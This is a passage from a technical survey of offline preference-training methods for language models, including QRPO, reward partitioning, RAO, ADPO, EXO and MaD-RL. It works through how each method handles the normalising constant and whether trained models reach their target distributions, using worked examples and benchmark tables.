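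Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This constant is the same for every prompt. It is 1.718 for β = 1 and about 2,203 for β = 0.1. The loss is the regression loss from the start of the section with q in place of r:

L_QRPO = E[(q(x,y) − β log Z − βℓ(y))²]

The trainer still has to estimate the quantiles. Before training, Matrenok and colleagues generate n responses to each prompt from the reference model, score them, and use the fraction that score no higher than the training response as the estimate. Its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is never more than 0.16 for n = 10. Dividing by β gives the error in the log-ratio, which can be 1.6 at β = 0.1, or a factor of about 5 in the response's target probability. This error is large, but tiny compared with the error in estimating Z(x) directly.

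### What quantiles discard

Quantiles keep the order of the rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. C's quantile would be 1 whether its reward was ln 4 or 100. A prompt whose answers are all about equally good also gets the same spread of goals as one whose best answer is far better than the rest. QRPO therefore gives exact probabilities for a different target distribution, one that depends only on rank.

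When β is small, no response can be more than about 1/β times as likely under this target distribution as under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the limit is a factor of about ten. Matrenok and colleagues show that the target distribution approximates a best-of-N policy with N = 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, that policy samples eleven responses from the reference model and keeps the best.

They also allow a further function f to be applied to the quantile, as long as Z = ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt is finite. For example, a suitable f gives the rewards a standard normal distribution, and Z is then exp(1/(2β²)). But the trainer chooses the shape of the distribution, so f does not restore the original gaps between rewards. In preliminary tests, using log q instead of q made the results slightly worse.

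The formula fails when rewards take only a few values. If there are fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues advise counting how often each one occurs. In the four-response example, the quantiles are 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B and D, and 1 for C. At β = 1 the correct constant for these quantiles is 2.031, but the formula gives 1.718, which would make the targets sum to 1.18. With the correct constant, the targets for A, B, C and D are 0.294, 0.329, 0.268 and 0.110. C is now less likely than A, whereas the original rewards made it twice as likely as A.

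Few responses have a target probability above their reference probability. To have one, a response needs a quantile above β log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. If the training responses come from the reference model, perfect training would therefore lower the probability of 77 per cent of them at β = 0.1 and 95 per cent at β = 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues saw this pattern on a preference dataset in which preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but at β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely.

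### QRPO in chat and programming

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits reward gaps with a squared loss. They trained 225 models for each method and chose the best on separate validation data. ArmoRM, an explicit reward model, scored all the responses. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback or Magpie-Air. A model stronger than the starting models wrote the Magpie-Air responses. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores as percentages.

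| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, although DPO had a higher uncorrected score than QRPO with both Mistral models. The comparison with REBEL is the most informative because both methods train on the reward model's scores. QRPO led REBEL by 3.7 to 10.3 points. However, QRPO both uses a pointwise loss and replaces the rewards with quantiles, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

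In the programming experiments, the reward was the share of a LeetCode problem's test cases that the code passed. QRPO raised the average pass rate of the Llama model from 20.9 to 32.7 per cent, compared with 30.2 for DPO, 26.1 for REBEL and 22.3 for SimPO. QRPO and REBEL also showed less bias towards long answers than DPO and SimPO. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that ArmoRM's scores, which its developers corrected for length, lose that correction when they become preference labels.

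Exact targets explain little of these gains. QRPO used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so it works much like a label for whether a response beat the reference. The best chat results also came at β = 0.0003, where a response with a quantile of 0.9 has a target log-ratio of about −325, which no useful policy would come near. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the improvement to generalisation. In their explanation, training lowers the probability of poor responses more than that of good ones, and even better responses gain probability without explicit control over where it goes. They observed sharp deterioration later in such runs and consider the setting unsafe for training on many tasks at once.

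At β = 0.1, the quantile estimates mattered more. When the training responses came from the reference model, performance improved steadily as the number of reference responses grew. When they came from a stronger model, one to three reference responses were nearly enough, because most training responses scored higher than almost all of the reference model's responses.

### Reward partitioning

The stored responses can also supply the constant directly. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, use DRO's squared error without its second network and estimate Z(x) as

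Ẑ(x) = Σⱼ π_ref(yⱼ|x) exp(rⱼ/β), summed over the dataset's responses to the prompt

This is the definition of Z(x) summed over only the stored responses. For A and C it gives 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so the target probability is 0.333 for A and 0.667 for C. The target probabilities of the stored responses always sum to one, so every other response has a target probability of zero.

For real text the omission is enormous, because a few stored responses have almost none of the reference model's probability. If a prompt has only one response, Ẑ(x) equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β), the reward cancels, and the response's target probability is 1 even if the user gave it a thumbs-down. With several responses, the rewards still determine their relative probabilities correctly, but minimizing the loss also requires a huge increase in their total probability. The method then resembles supervised fine-tuning on all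 the stored responses. Faye and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends on good coverage of high-reward responses, and suggest that a learned correction might help.

The main experiment on reward partitioning used UltraFeedback and Flan-T5 models with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters. A Mistral model and a Llama model judged the answers. Reward partitioning beat DRO in 83 to 85 per cent of comparisons according to Mistral, and in 65 to 75 per cent according to Llama. It beat the starting model about as often, in 83 to 84 per cent of comparisons according to Mistral and 64 to 73 per cent according to Llama. The DRO baseline therefore seems to have improved little on the starting model, whereas Richemond and colleagues' version of DRO beat its own starting model about four times out of five. Much of reward partitioning's advantage over DRO may be due to this weak baseline.

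Removing Ẑ(x) from the loss made the answers much worse, and both judges preferred the full method in more than 90 per cent of comparisons. Some form of normalisation clearly helps in this set-up, but the test did not compare Ẑ(x) with other forms.

### The methods side by side

The fourth column shows the result each method would give for the four-response example at β = 1 if it trained only on A and C. C's correct probability is 0.40.

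| Method | Treatment of Z(x) | Data for each prompt | C's probability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA | cancels it | two or more scored responses | twice A's, otherwise free | probabilities can fall together |
| NCA | averages over K responses | several scored responses from the reference model | 0.32 | wrong level when K is small |
| DRO | learns it with a second network | one scored response | twice A's, otherwise free | the network can absorb a joint fall |
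| QRPO | calculates it from quantiles | one scored response, plus scored samples from the reference model | 0.27 | ignores the size of reward gaps |
| Reward partitioning | sums over stored responses | several scored responses | 0.67 | leaves no probability for other responses |

QRPO's figure is correct, but for a different problem, because it assumes exact quantiles and the constant for discrete rewards. The other methods keep the original rewards but either leave the level undetermined or set it incorrectly. Reward Alignment Optimization is designed to get extra information about the constant from responses that begin with the same text.

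The published results are not enough to rank the methods. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO because it requires training two networks jointly and has no open implementation, and Faye and colleagues tested neither NCA nor QRPO. In addition, the main results in all four papers measure answer quality. A policy can write better answers while its probabilities are far from their targets, as QRPO's best chat models probably did, so testing whether a method reaches its targets requires measuring the probabilities directly.

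## Using shared prefixes to relate normalising constants

The methods in the last section treat each prompt's normalising constant as a separate unknown. But a language model generates text from left to right, so a prompt followed by the first few words of a response is itself a prompt, with its own constant. We can work out either constant from the other if we know the target probability of those few words.

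### The prefix identity

Let u be the opening of a response to x, and let v be any continuation that completes it. Write π(u|x) for the prefix probability of u, which *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines as the probability that a sampled text begins with u. For a language model this is easy to compute, as the product of the probabilities of the tokens in u. For the target distribution we have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with u:

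π∗(u|x) = Σ π_ref(u|x) π_ref(v|x,u) exp(r(x,uv)/β) / Z(x), summed over every continuation v

The factor π_ref(u|x) is the same in every term. Apart from it and Z(x), what remains is the normalising constant of the extended prompt,

Z(x,u) = Σ π_ref(v|x,u) exp(r(x,uv)/β)

and therefore

π∗(u|x)/π_ref(u|x) = Z(x,u)/Z(x)

If u is already a complete response, Z(x,u) is just exp(r/β), and the identity becomes the formula for the target distribution.

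In the four-response example with β = 1, suppose A and B begin with the prefix u, while C and D begin with a different prefix, w. The reference model gives u a probability of 0.7. After u, it continues to A with probability 4/7 and to B with probability 3/7, so Z(x,u) = 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 2 = 10/7 ≈ 1.429. Dividing this by Z(x) = 2 gives 0.714, which is also the ratio of u's target probability to its reference probability, 0.5/0.7. For w, Z(x,w) ≈ 3.333 and Z(x,w)/Z(x) ≈ 1.667, so its probability rises from 0.3 under the reference model to 0.5 under the target.

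The derivation assumes that the reward gives the completed text the same score whether u counts as part of the response or part of the prompt. Suppose a reward model adds ln 2 to every score when u is in the prompt. This shifts the scores of A and B equally, so the choice between them is unaffected. But Z(x,u) doubles, and the identity then gives u a target probability of 1, which leaves zero probability for C and D. A reward model's zero point is irrelevant when we treat each prompt alone, but it matters when we relate the normalising constants of different prompts. In a conversation, for example, the prompt for the second reply contains the first reply, so a reward model that scores only the latest reply would violate the assumption.

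### The constant as a value

In reinforcement learning, the value of a position is the reward that the best policy can still expect from there. The soft value also subtracts the KL penalty that the policy will pay on the way. The best policy's net score for a prompt is β log Z(x), as the derivation of the target distribution showed, and the same argument from a prefix onwards gives V∗(x,u) = β log Z(x,u). The identity then becomes

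β log[π∗(u|x)/π_ref(u|x)] = V∗(x,u) − V∗(x)

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this relation for single tokens from the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a position in terms of the positions that can follow it. If the reward arrives only at the end, beta times the log-ratio of every token before the last equals the change in value that the token brings. For the last token, it equals the reward minus the value just before that token.

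In the example, the value is 0.693 at the start, 0.357 after u and 1.204 after w. If each response consists of an opening and one more token, the target log-ratios are:

| Response | Opening | Last token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.336 | −0.357 | −0.693 |
| B | −0.336 | 0.336 | 0 |
| C | 0.511 | 0.182 | 0.693 |
| D | 0.511 | −0.511 | 0 |

B and D both keep their reference probability, although B follows a poor opening with a good continuation and D does the reverse. The soft value after u is 0.357, which lies between the reference model's average reward of 0.297 and the best available reward of 0.693. As β falls, the soft value moves from the average towards the best.

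*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation from the chain rule of probability, without any reinforcement learning. An energy-based model scores complete texts and normalises over all of them, as the target distribution does. The paper proves that each such model corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and that the logarithm of its normalising constant equals the soft value of the prompt. A model that picks one token at a time can therefore, in principle, take every possible continuation into account.

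Converting next-token scores to token rewards takes a small, separate calculation at each position. The reverse takes far more computation, because it means working backwards from the last token through every possible text.

Sampling methods use the same quantity under another name. Sequential Monte Carlo generates many texts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying promising ones along the way. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) guides this process with "twist functions". The optimal twists turn the base model's probability of each prefix into the target's, and need to be correct only up to a constant for each length. Comparing prefixes of equal length therefore doesn't require Z(x), much as DPO can compare two responses without it.

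### Constants that remain unknown

The identity relates the constants but does not give the value of any of them. Z(x,u) is still a sum over every continuation. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (2020) uses a constant of this kind for each prefix, and the sum has about 10¹⁸⁸ terms when 40 tokens remain to be generated. Direct summation is practical only when one or two tokens remain.

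Estimating Z(x,u) from samples may be easier than estimating Z(x), because a long prefix usually narrows the range of possible rewards. For normally distributed rewards, β = 0.5 and a hundred samples, Matrenok and colleagues' formula gives an error in the logarithm of the constant of about 0.73 if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.07 if the prefix reduces that to 0.3. But recovering Z(x) from Z(x,u) requires π∗(u|x), which is unknown. We could use the current policy's probability instead, but any error in it would carry over to the estimate of Z(x).

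Splitting one response into prefixes doesn't help either, because each new equation brings a new unknown constant. The earlier policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.01, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.67. If only A and C have scores, both scores are consistent with Z(x) = 40. The policy gives u a probability of 0.31 and w a probability of 0.69, so the identity gives Z(x,u) = 17.7 and Z(x,w) = 92. Every equation along A and C holds, even though all three constants are far too large.

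A score for B would expose the error, since B's reward implies that Z(x,u) is 0.89, but the reward gap between A and B would reveal as much. The identity is useful instead because it reduces the number of unknowns. The prompts x, (x,u) and (x,w) would otherwise have three unrelated constants, but with the identity, one constant and the probabilities of the two openings determine the other two.

The value of a prefix can't be read reliably from an ordinary reward model, or from the language model's own next-token scores before the softmax function normalises them. Xie, Xu and colleagues warn in *From Outcomes to Processes* that reward models trained on complete responses score incomplete ones inconsistently. Rafailov and Hejna show that adding a constant to all the next-token scores at one position changes the implied value but none of the probabilities.

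### Reward Alignment Optimization

*Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, ACL conference, July 2026) introduces a pointwise training method, RAO. An explicit reward model specifies an exact target probability for each response, and the policy trains offline towards it. The method's central principle, which Li and colleagues call "prefix consistency", links the normalising constants of prompts that share a prefix.

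The general identity also provides a link of this kind, although their principle may take a different form. Treat (x,u) and (x,w) as two prompts that both begin with x. Dividing one identity by the other gives

Z(x,w)/Z(x,u) = [π∗(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] / [π∗(u|x)/π_ref(u|x)]

which is 2.33 in the example. A trainer who had settled one prompt's constant could get the other's from the probabilities of the words in which the prompts differ. There are two obstacles. Preference training normally ignores the prompt's own tokens, so the policy's probabilities for them are a by-product. The rewards must also be comparable across prompts, and a reward model that learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt may not have a common zero point.

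According to the abstract, RAO "decouples target reward differentials from bias terms". The target formula itself suggests what this could mean. Let r̄ be the average reward of the stored responses to a prompt. The target log-ratio of each response is

r(x,y)/β − log Z(x) = (r(x,y) − r̄)/β + (r̄/β − log Z(x))

The first bracket differs between responses and doesn't involve the constant, while the second is the same for all of them. With β = 1, the first bracket is 0.347 for C and −0.347 for B, and the second is 0.347 for both, so the goals are 0.693 and 0. A squared-error loss splits the same way, into the variance of the errors and the square of their average. Pairwise losses control only the variance. This split applies to any pointwise regression, but RAO's actual loss may treat the two parts differently.

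Li and colleagues also claim that RAO prevents the probability of preferred responses from falling. This cannot be true of every preferred response if the policy is trained towards the exact RLHF target, because that target makes some preferred responses less likely, such as B at β = ½. Either RAO sets the shared part high enough to prevent these falls and therefore trains the policy towards a different distribution, or the claim covers only falls that the target doesn't require.

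According to the abstract, RAO also makes better use of reward information within and across prompts, consistently outperformed existing direct alignment algorithms on several base models, and makes the target distribution controllable. The abstract gives no figures for these claims, so they are weaker evidence than the measured results for the other methods.

### ADPO and comparisons at every prefix

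Autoregressive DPO (ADPO) also works with prefixes, but it removes their constants where RAO relates them. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, object that DPO applies the Bradley-Terry model only to complete responses, although the policy writes them token by token. They assume a reward for every prefix, with the prefix rewards adding up to the reward of the response, and apply the Bradley-Terry model at each step. Writing ℓᵢ for the log-ratio of the i-th token given the text before it, the loss is

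L_ADPO = −E[Σᵢ log σ(βℓᵢ(y_w) − βℓᵢ(y_l))]

DPO adds up the token log-ratios and then applies the sigmoid once, whereas ADPO applies the sigmoid at every token and then adds up the results. In their main experiments, Oi and colleagues divide each response into 256 segments and compare the responses segment by segment. With one segment, ADPO is the same as DPO. Xiao and colleagues' POET shortens the longer response but still makes a single comparison.

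The product of the step-by-step probabilities is the chance that the preferred response wins every comparison. If two evenly matched responses have two segments each, each response has a ¼ chance of winning both comparisons. The remaining ½ is the chance that they win one each, a split result that a preference label cannot record. Excluding split results turns the formula back into DPO's.

After the first token, the two responses usually have different prefixes, so the constants no longer cancel as Z(x) does in DPO. Oi and colleagues subtract each prefix's constant from the reward before comparing the responses. This constant is a sum over the next token only, and it drops out of the loss, so it never has to be computed.

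Because ADPO normalises at every token, its distribution generally differs from the RLHF target. If the whole reward arrives with the last token, for example, nothing distinguishes u from w at the first step, so they keep their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and C ends up with 0.24 instead of 0.40. Normalising token by token does give the RLHF target if each prefix's reward equals the change in soft value it brings. Oi and colleagues state that ADPO preserves the optimal policy however the reward is divided, but their proof sums all the prefix terms and normalises once over complete responses, rather than at every token.

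ADPO also separates responses further than DPO at the same β. If 80 per cent of people prefer C to A, DPO's best total margin is ln 4. ADPO's loss is lowest when each segment has a margin of ln 4, so with two segments the odds of C against A change by a factor of 16 instead of 4. A larger β could correct the total, but the margin would still be split equally between the segments. In the target, the opening contributes 0.847 to the gap of ln 4 (about 1.386) and the last token contributes 0.539.

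This does not mean that ADPO gives worse answers. Oi and colleagues trained four base models on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and tested them on new GSM8K problems and on Math500. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | Math500, DPO | Math500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4 | 68.1 | 18.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0 | 78.3 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
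| Qwen-3-8B | 87.0 | 88.1 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.8 | 70.0 | 32.0 | 33.4 |

ADPO did better in every case, by more than the variation between three training runs, and took at most 5.7 per cent longer to train. With Llama-3-70B, it led by 1.1 points on GSM8K. Dividing responses into only two segments helped little, and it slightly lowered the GSM8K score with Llama and Gemma.

Some of the advantage may come from the stronger separation. Oi and colleagues tried betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With each method at its best beta, ADPO's lead on GSM8K ranged from 0.8 points with Qwen to 4.2 with Llama. But with Gemma and Qwen, DPO did best at 0.5, the lowest value tested, so an even lower beta might have improved it. ADPO's answers also tended to be longer, and with Gemma on Math500 their average length more than doubled.

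In chat, ADPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score to 45.8 per cent, compared with 40.3 for DPO and 44.7 for SimPO, with standard errors of about 0.8 points. On Arena-Hard, ADPO scored 34.4, DPO 32.6 and SimPO 33.8, with standard errors of about 1.4 points. ADPO is therefore clearly better than DPO only on AlpacaEval 2, and its lead over SimPO on both benchmarks could be due to chance.

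In the mathematics runs, ADPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, so training avoided likelihood displacement. The loss doesn't guarantee this, because it still depends only on differences between log-ratios, computed at each segment instead of once per response. It doesn't fix the probability of either response.

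## Whether trained models reach the target distribution

A training method controls a model's output distribution if the trained model's probabilities match those the trainer specified. The RAO abstract claims this kind of control but gives no numbers for it.

### Four tests of control

Suppose a trainer specifies the target for the four-response example at β = 1 and trains a policy on scores for A and C. Four measurements would show how close the policy came to the target.

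| Measurement | Result for a policy that matches the target |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the training responses | −1.609 for A, −0.916 for C |
| Log-probability of unseen responses | −1.204 for B, −2.303 for D |
| Frequencies in 1,000 samples | about 400 answers of C, give or take 15 |
| Change when the trainer halves β and trains again | C rises from 0.4 to 0.615, B falls from 0.3 to 0.231 |

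These tests catch different failures. A policy can match A and C exactly and still divide the remaining probability wrongly between B and D, which shows up only in the log-probabilities of unseen responses and in the samples. A match at a single β could also be a coincidence. If the trainer has control, doubling β halves the gap between any two log-ratios.

Without a good estimate of Z(x), a trainer working with real text can check only the differences between log-ratios. NCA's likelihood curves, for example, show that preferred responses become more likely, but not whether they end up at the right probability. Frequencies are easiest to check for broad categories, such as the language of an answer, because the same long response almost never occurs twice.

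Win rates don't measure whether a trained model has reached the target distribution. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exact target at β = 1 beats the reference model in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, while a policy that always answers C wins 68.7 per cent. Swapping the probabilities of B and D leaves the target's win rate unchanged, because the two answers have equal rewards. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. A policy that has collapsed onto a few good answers scores well on every measure that grades one output at a time, and only measures of the whole distribution, such as diversity, reveal the collapse.

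A low training loss is not evidence of control either. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) interprets several preference losses as estimates of the divergence between preferred and rejected responses. On this reading, the lowest loss that training can reach depends on how different the two groups are, not on how close the policy is to the target.

### Small errors and long responses

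Small errors per token can add up to a large error over a whole response. If the policy's log-probability is too high by 0.01 at every token, the total error over 500 tokens is 5, which makes the response e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as it should be. If errors of the same size had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the response's probability would typically be off by a factor of about 1.25. A test therefore has to add up the errors over complete responses, because a consistent bias can look negligible when averaged per token.

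Even if a model matched the target probabilities of its training responses exactly, this would determine very little of what it writes, because nearly all of its probability would be on responses not used to compute the loss. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Suppose the dataset contains four such responses to a prompt, and their target probabilities are a thousand times higher. A policy that met all four targets would write about 2 × 10¹⁹ responses, on average, before it reproduced one of them.

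Exact targets for long responses therefore affect what a model generates only through generalisation, in that training on them changes the shared parameters, which changes the probabilities of other texts. Short answers are an exception because a single word such as "No" can have most of the probability.

### When the model cannot represent the target

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy can in principle match the target. If it cannot, the result depends on which divergence training minimises. The forward KL divergence, KL(π∗ ‖ π), averages over the target's responses and becomes large if the policy gives low probability to responses that are likely under the target. The reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π∗), averages over the policy's own responses and becomes large if the policy often produces responses that are unlikely under the target. The RLHF objective minimises the reverse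 divergence, as the derivation of the target distribution showed.

An invented example shows the difference. A model has to thank someone in two words, either "merci beaucoup" or "thank you", but it chooses each word without regard to the other. The reference model picks French or English with equal probability for each word, so half of its replies mix the languages. A reply in one language has a reward of 1 and a mixed reply has a reward of 0. At β = 0.257, the target and the best policies within the model's limits are:

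| Reply | Target | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| Mixed | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.047 |

Forward KL spreads the policy over both languages, and half of the replies are mixed at every β. Reverse KL concentrates the policy on one language, although English would have done equally well. Changing β does not help here either. The best policy stays at the reference model until β falls below ½, then moves towards one language. At β = 0.1, only about one reply in 11,000 is mixed, but the other language has practically disappeared.

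*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument for any task with valid and invalid outputs. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model restricted to its valid outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. A network that cannot represent this distribution has to trade validity against divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.01, one extra percentage point of valid outputs offsets one unit of KL divergence. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that training will then favour policies that produce valid outputs very reliably but only a few different ones.

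Real language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so their limits are less severe. But the target's next-token probabilities can depend on every possible continuation, and a network does only a limited amount of computation per token, so it may not be able to compute them exactly.

### EXO and the divergence behind DPO

In *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO minimises the forward KL divergence, although it is derived from an objective that minimises the reverse one. They first generalise DPO to K responses with reward scores, which gives InfoNCA's loss, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ and qᵢ are response i's shares according to the reward model and the policy, respectively. If the responses come from the reference model, the gradient of this loss approaches that of KL(π∗ ‖ π) as K grows.

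Their own method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), swaps the two distributions:

L_EXO = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

As K grows, the gradient of EXO's loss approaches that of KL(π ‖ π∗), so EXO moves the policy in the same direction as RLHF even when the policy cannot represent the target. For C and A alone, both losses are lowest when the policy's share for C is 0.8. The choice of loss matters only if the policy cannot fit all the shares at once.

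DPO is linked to forward KL only in an idealised setting, with many responses per prompt and reward scores instead of preference labels. Ordinary DPO trains on one labelled pair per prompt, which does not determine the absolute probabilities of the two responses.

Ji and colleagues compared trained policies with the exact target on a task where they knew the reward. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone with GPT-2-large. They sampled 256 continuations of a randomly chosen prompt from the reference model and estimated how much each policy had raised or lowered each continuation's probability. EXO's policy was close to the target on the continuations most likely under the reference model. DPO's policy gave too much probability to unlikely continuations, as expected from forward KL.

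Few experiments test the target this directly, but this one checks only the relative probabilities of typical responses, not their absolute probabilities. The estimate rescales the 256 probability ratios so that they average one. If a policy had moved nine-tenths of its probability to text that the reference model never writes, all 256 ratios would fall tenfold and the plot would look the same.

EXO also produced better answers. In a test on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia-2.8B, EXO and DPO's general form trained on scores from the same reward model. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the starting model's 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.0 per cent for DPO's general form and 77.0 per cent for PPO. When trained on labels only, EXO won 83.0 per cent of the time and DPO 57.0 per cent. The two methods differ in more than their divergence in this second comparison, because EXO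 has to replace the labels 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε to keep its loss finite, which also gives it a finite best margin.

### Guarantees from distribution-learning theory

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives conditions under which training on preferences does reach a target. It drops the reward and assumes an ideal language model π∗ whose own probabilities determine people's choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = π∗(y₁|x)^γ / (π∗(y₁|x)^γ + π∗(y₂|x)^γ)

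The simplest of its three methods fits a policy to the labels by maximum likelihood, much like DPO without the reference model. With n preference pairs, the forward KL divergence of the trained policy from π∗ is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(C/γ²) × log(number of candidate policies)/n

so twice as much data halves the bound. The paper proves bounds with the same 1/n rate for a method that distils a reward model's preferences and for one that minimises reverse KL with reinforcement learning. The bound for the reverse-KL method is the better of the two when set against maximum likelihood, which the paper offers as an explanation of why RLHF tends to outperform DPO.

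The guarantee assumes that neither difficulty discussed above arises. One condition is that the set of candidate policies contains π∗, meaning the network can represent the target. Another is that C in the bound is finite, which means no candidate can be right on the kinds of responses in the dataset and wrong on those that π∗ would write. If the data contain only responses A and C, a candidate that gives them the right ratio but misjudges D makes the C in the bound infinite, and the bound becomes vacuous.

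The target also differs from RLHF's. With γ = 1, the preferences in the four-response example imply probabilities of 0.111, 0.222, 0.444 and 0.222 for A, B, C and D, whereas the RLHF target has 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. Two responses that people like equally must be equally probable under it, even if one has five words and the other five hundred. This consequence is hard to accept for language, although the paper defends its preference model as no more restrictive than usual.

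### Targets that move during training

A policy can also miss its target because the target changes. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) classify training methods by their target distribution and the divergence they minimise. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty, the target is the current policy restricted to its correct responses, so it changes as the policy does. Their classification does not include DPO.

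An ideal update would raise the total probability of correct responses and keep their relative proportions. Real updates use a finite sample, and Huang and colleagues show that the resulting noise reduces diversity on average, even when it favours no particular response. For example, if a policy gives two correct answers a probability of ½ each and refits itself to 100 of its own samples at every step, the expected probability of each answer stays at ½. But the expected product of the two probabilities shrinks by 1 per cent per step and is 63 per cent lower after 100 steps. If an answer is missing from all 100 samples at any step, its probability falls to zero and the policy cannot produce it again.

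The proposed remedy penalises only changes in the relative proportions of correct responses. In experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, it preserved the diversity of correct solutions about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and allowed higher accuracy. Offline regression on scores cannot cause this drift because its target depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β.

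### Targets that are themselves one-sided

A policy that gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer has not necessarily missed its target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) calculates how concentrated the target must be. Suppose the reference model uses the best strategy for a task with probability s, and its reward exceeds that of every other strategy by at least Δ. The target then gives it a probability of at least

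s / (s + (1 − s) exp(−Δ/β))

For s = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the target probability is 0.027 at β = 1 but 0.996 at β = 0.1. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, C's target probability is 0.998, so better training would only bring the policy closer to giving a single answer.

With a KL penalty, the target gives some probability to every response that the reference model can write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty therefore prevents collapse, but responses sampled from the target may still show little diversity. If s = 0.01, Δ = 1 and β = 0.05, all the other strategies together have a probability of at most one in five million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only counteracts the pull towards a single outcome, so its strength needs careful tuning.

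Changing β also does not alter the ratio between equally good answers. B and D have equal rewards, so B's target probability is three times D's at every β. A trainer who wants a different ratio has to change the rewards. The target matches a chosen distribution p when the rewards are β log[p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus any constant. In the example at β = 1, rewards of −0.470, −0.182, 0.223 and 0.916 would make A, B, C and D equally likely. These rewards no longer measure quality, since D has the highest only because the reference model seldom writes it.

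### MaD-RL and specified frequencies

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, trained models at Meta to match frequencies chosen in advance. Their method samples a group of responses to each prompt, sorts them into categories and rewards each response based on its category's target frequency, p∗, and observed frequency, p. They derived one reward from each of four measures of distance. The table shows the rewards in a group of 16 when p∗ is 0.2.

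| Measure | Reward | Category appears once | Category appears 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | p∗ − p | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Forward KL | p∗/p − 1 | 2.20 | −0.60 |
| Reverse KL | log(p∗/p) | 1.16 | −0.92 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log[(p∗ + p)/(2p)] | 0.37 | −0.18 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and never exceeds 0.693.

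In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to pick one of five correct options, such as the five oceans. One target gave each option a fifth of the answers. The other excluded the two options that come first in the alphabet and gave the rest a third each. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's answers and the target on the training topics and on eight new ones.

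| Training objective | Equal shares, training topics | Equal shares, new topics | Two excluded, training topics | Two excluded, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.200 |
| Forward KL | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.147 |
| Reverse KL | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.185 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 0.191 |

Because of sampling noise, even a perfect policy would score about 0.017 for equal shares and 0.008 for the other target. The trained models came reasonably close to both on familiar topics. On new topics, the second target required the model to apply the alphabetical rule to unfamiliar options, which it mostly failed to do. Spreading the answers equally over all five options would score about 0.16, and only the forward KL version did better. When the prompts no longer listed the options, the fit was even worse, and between 10 and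 24 per cent of answers to new topics were not among the five options.

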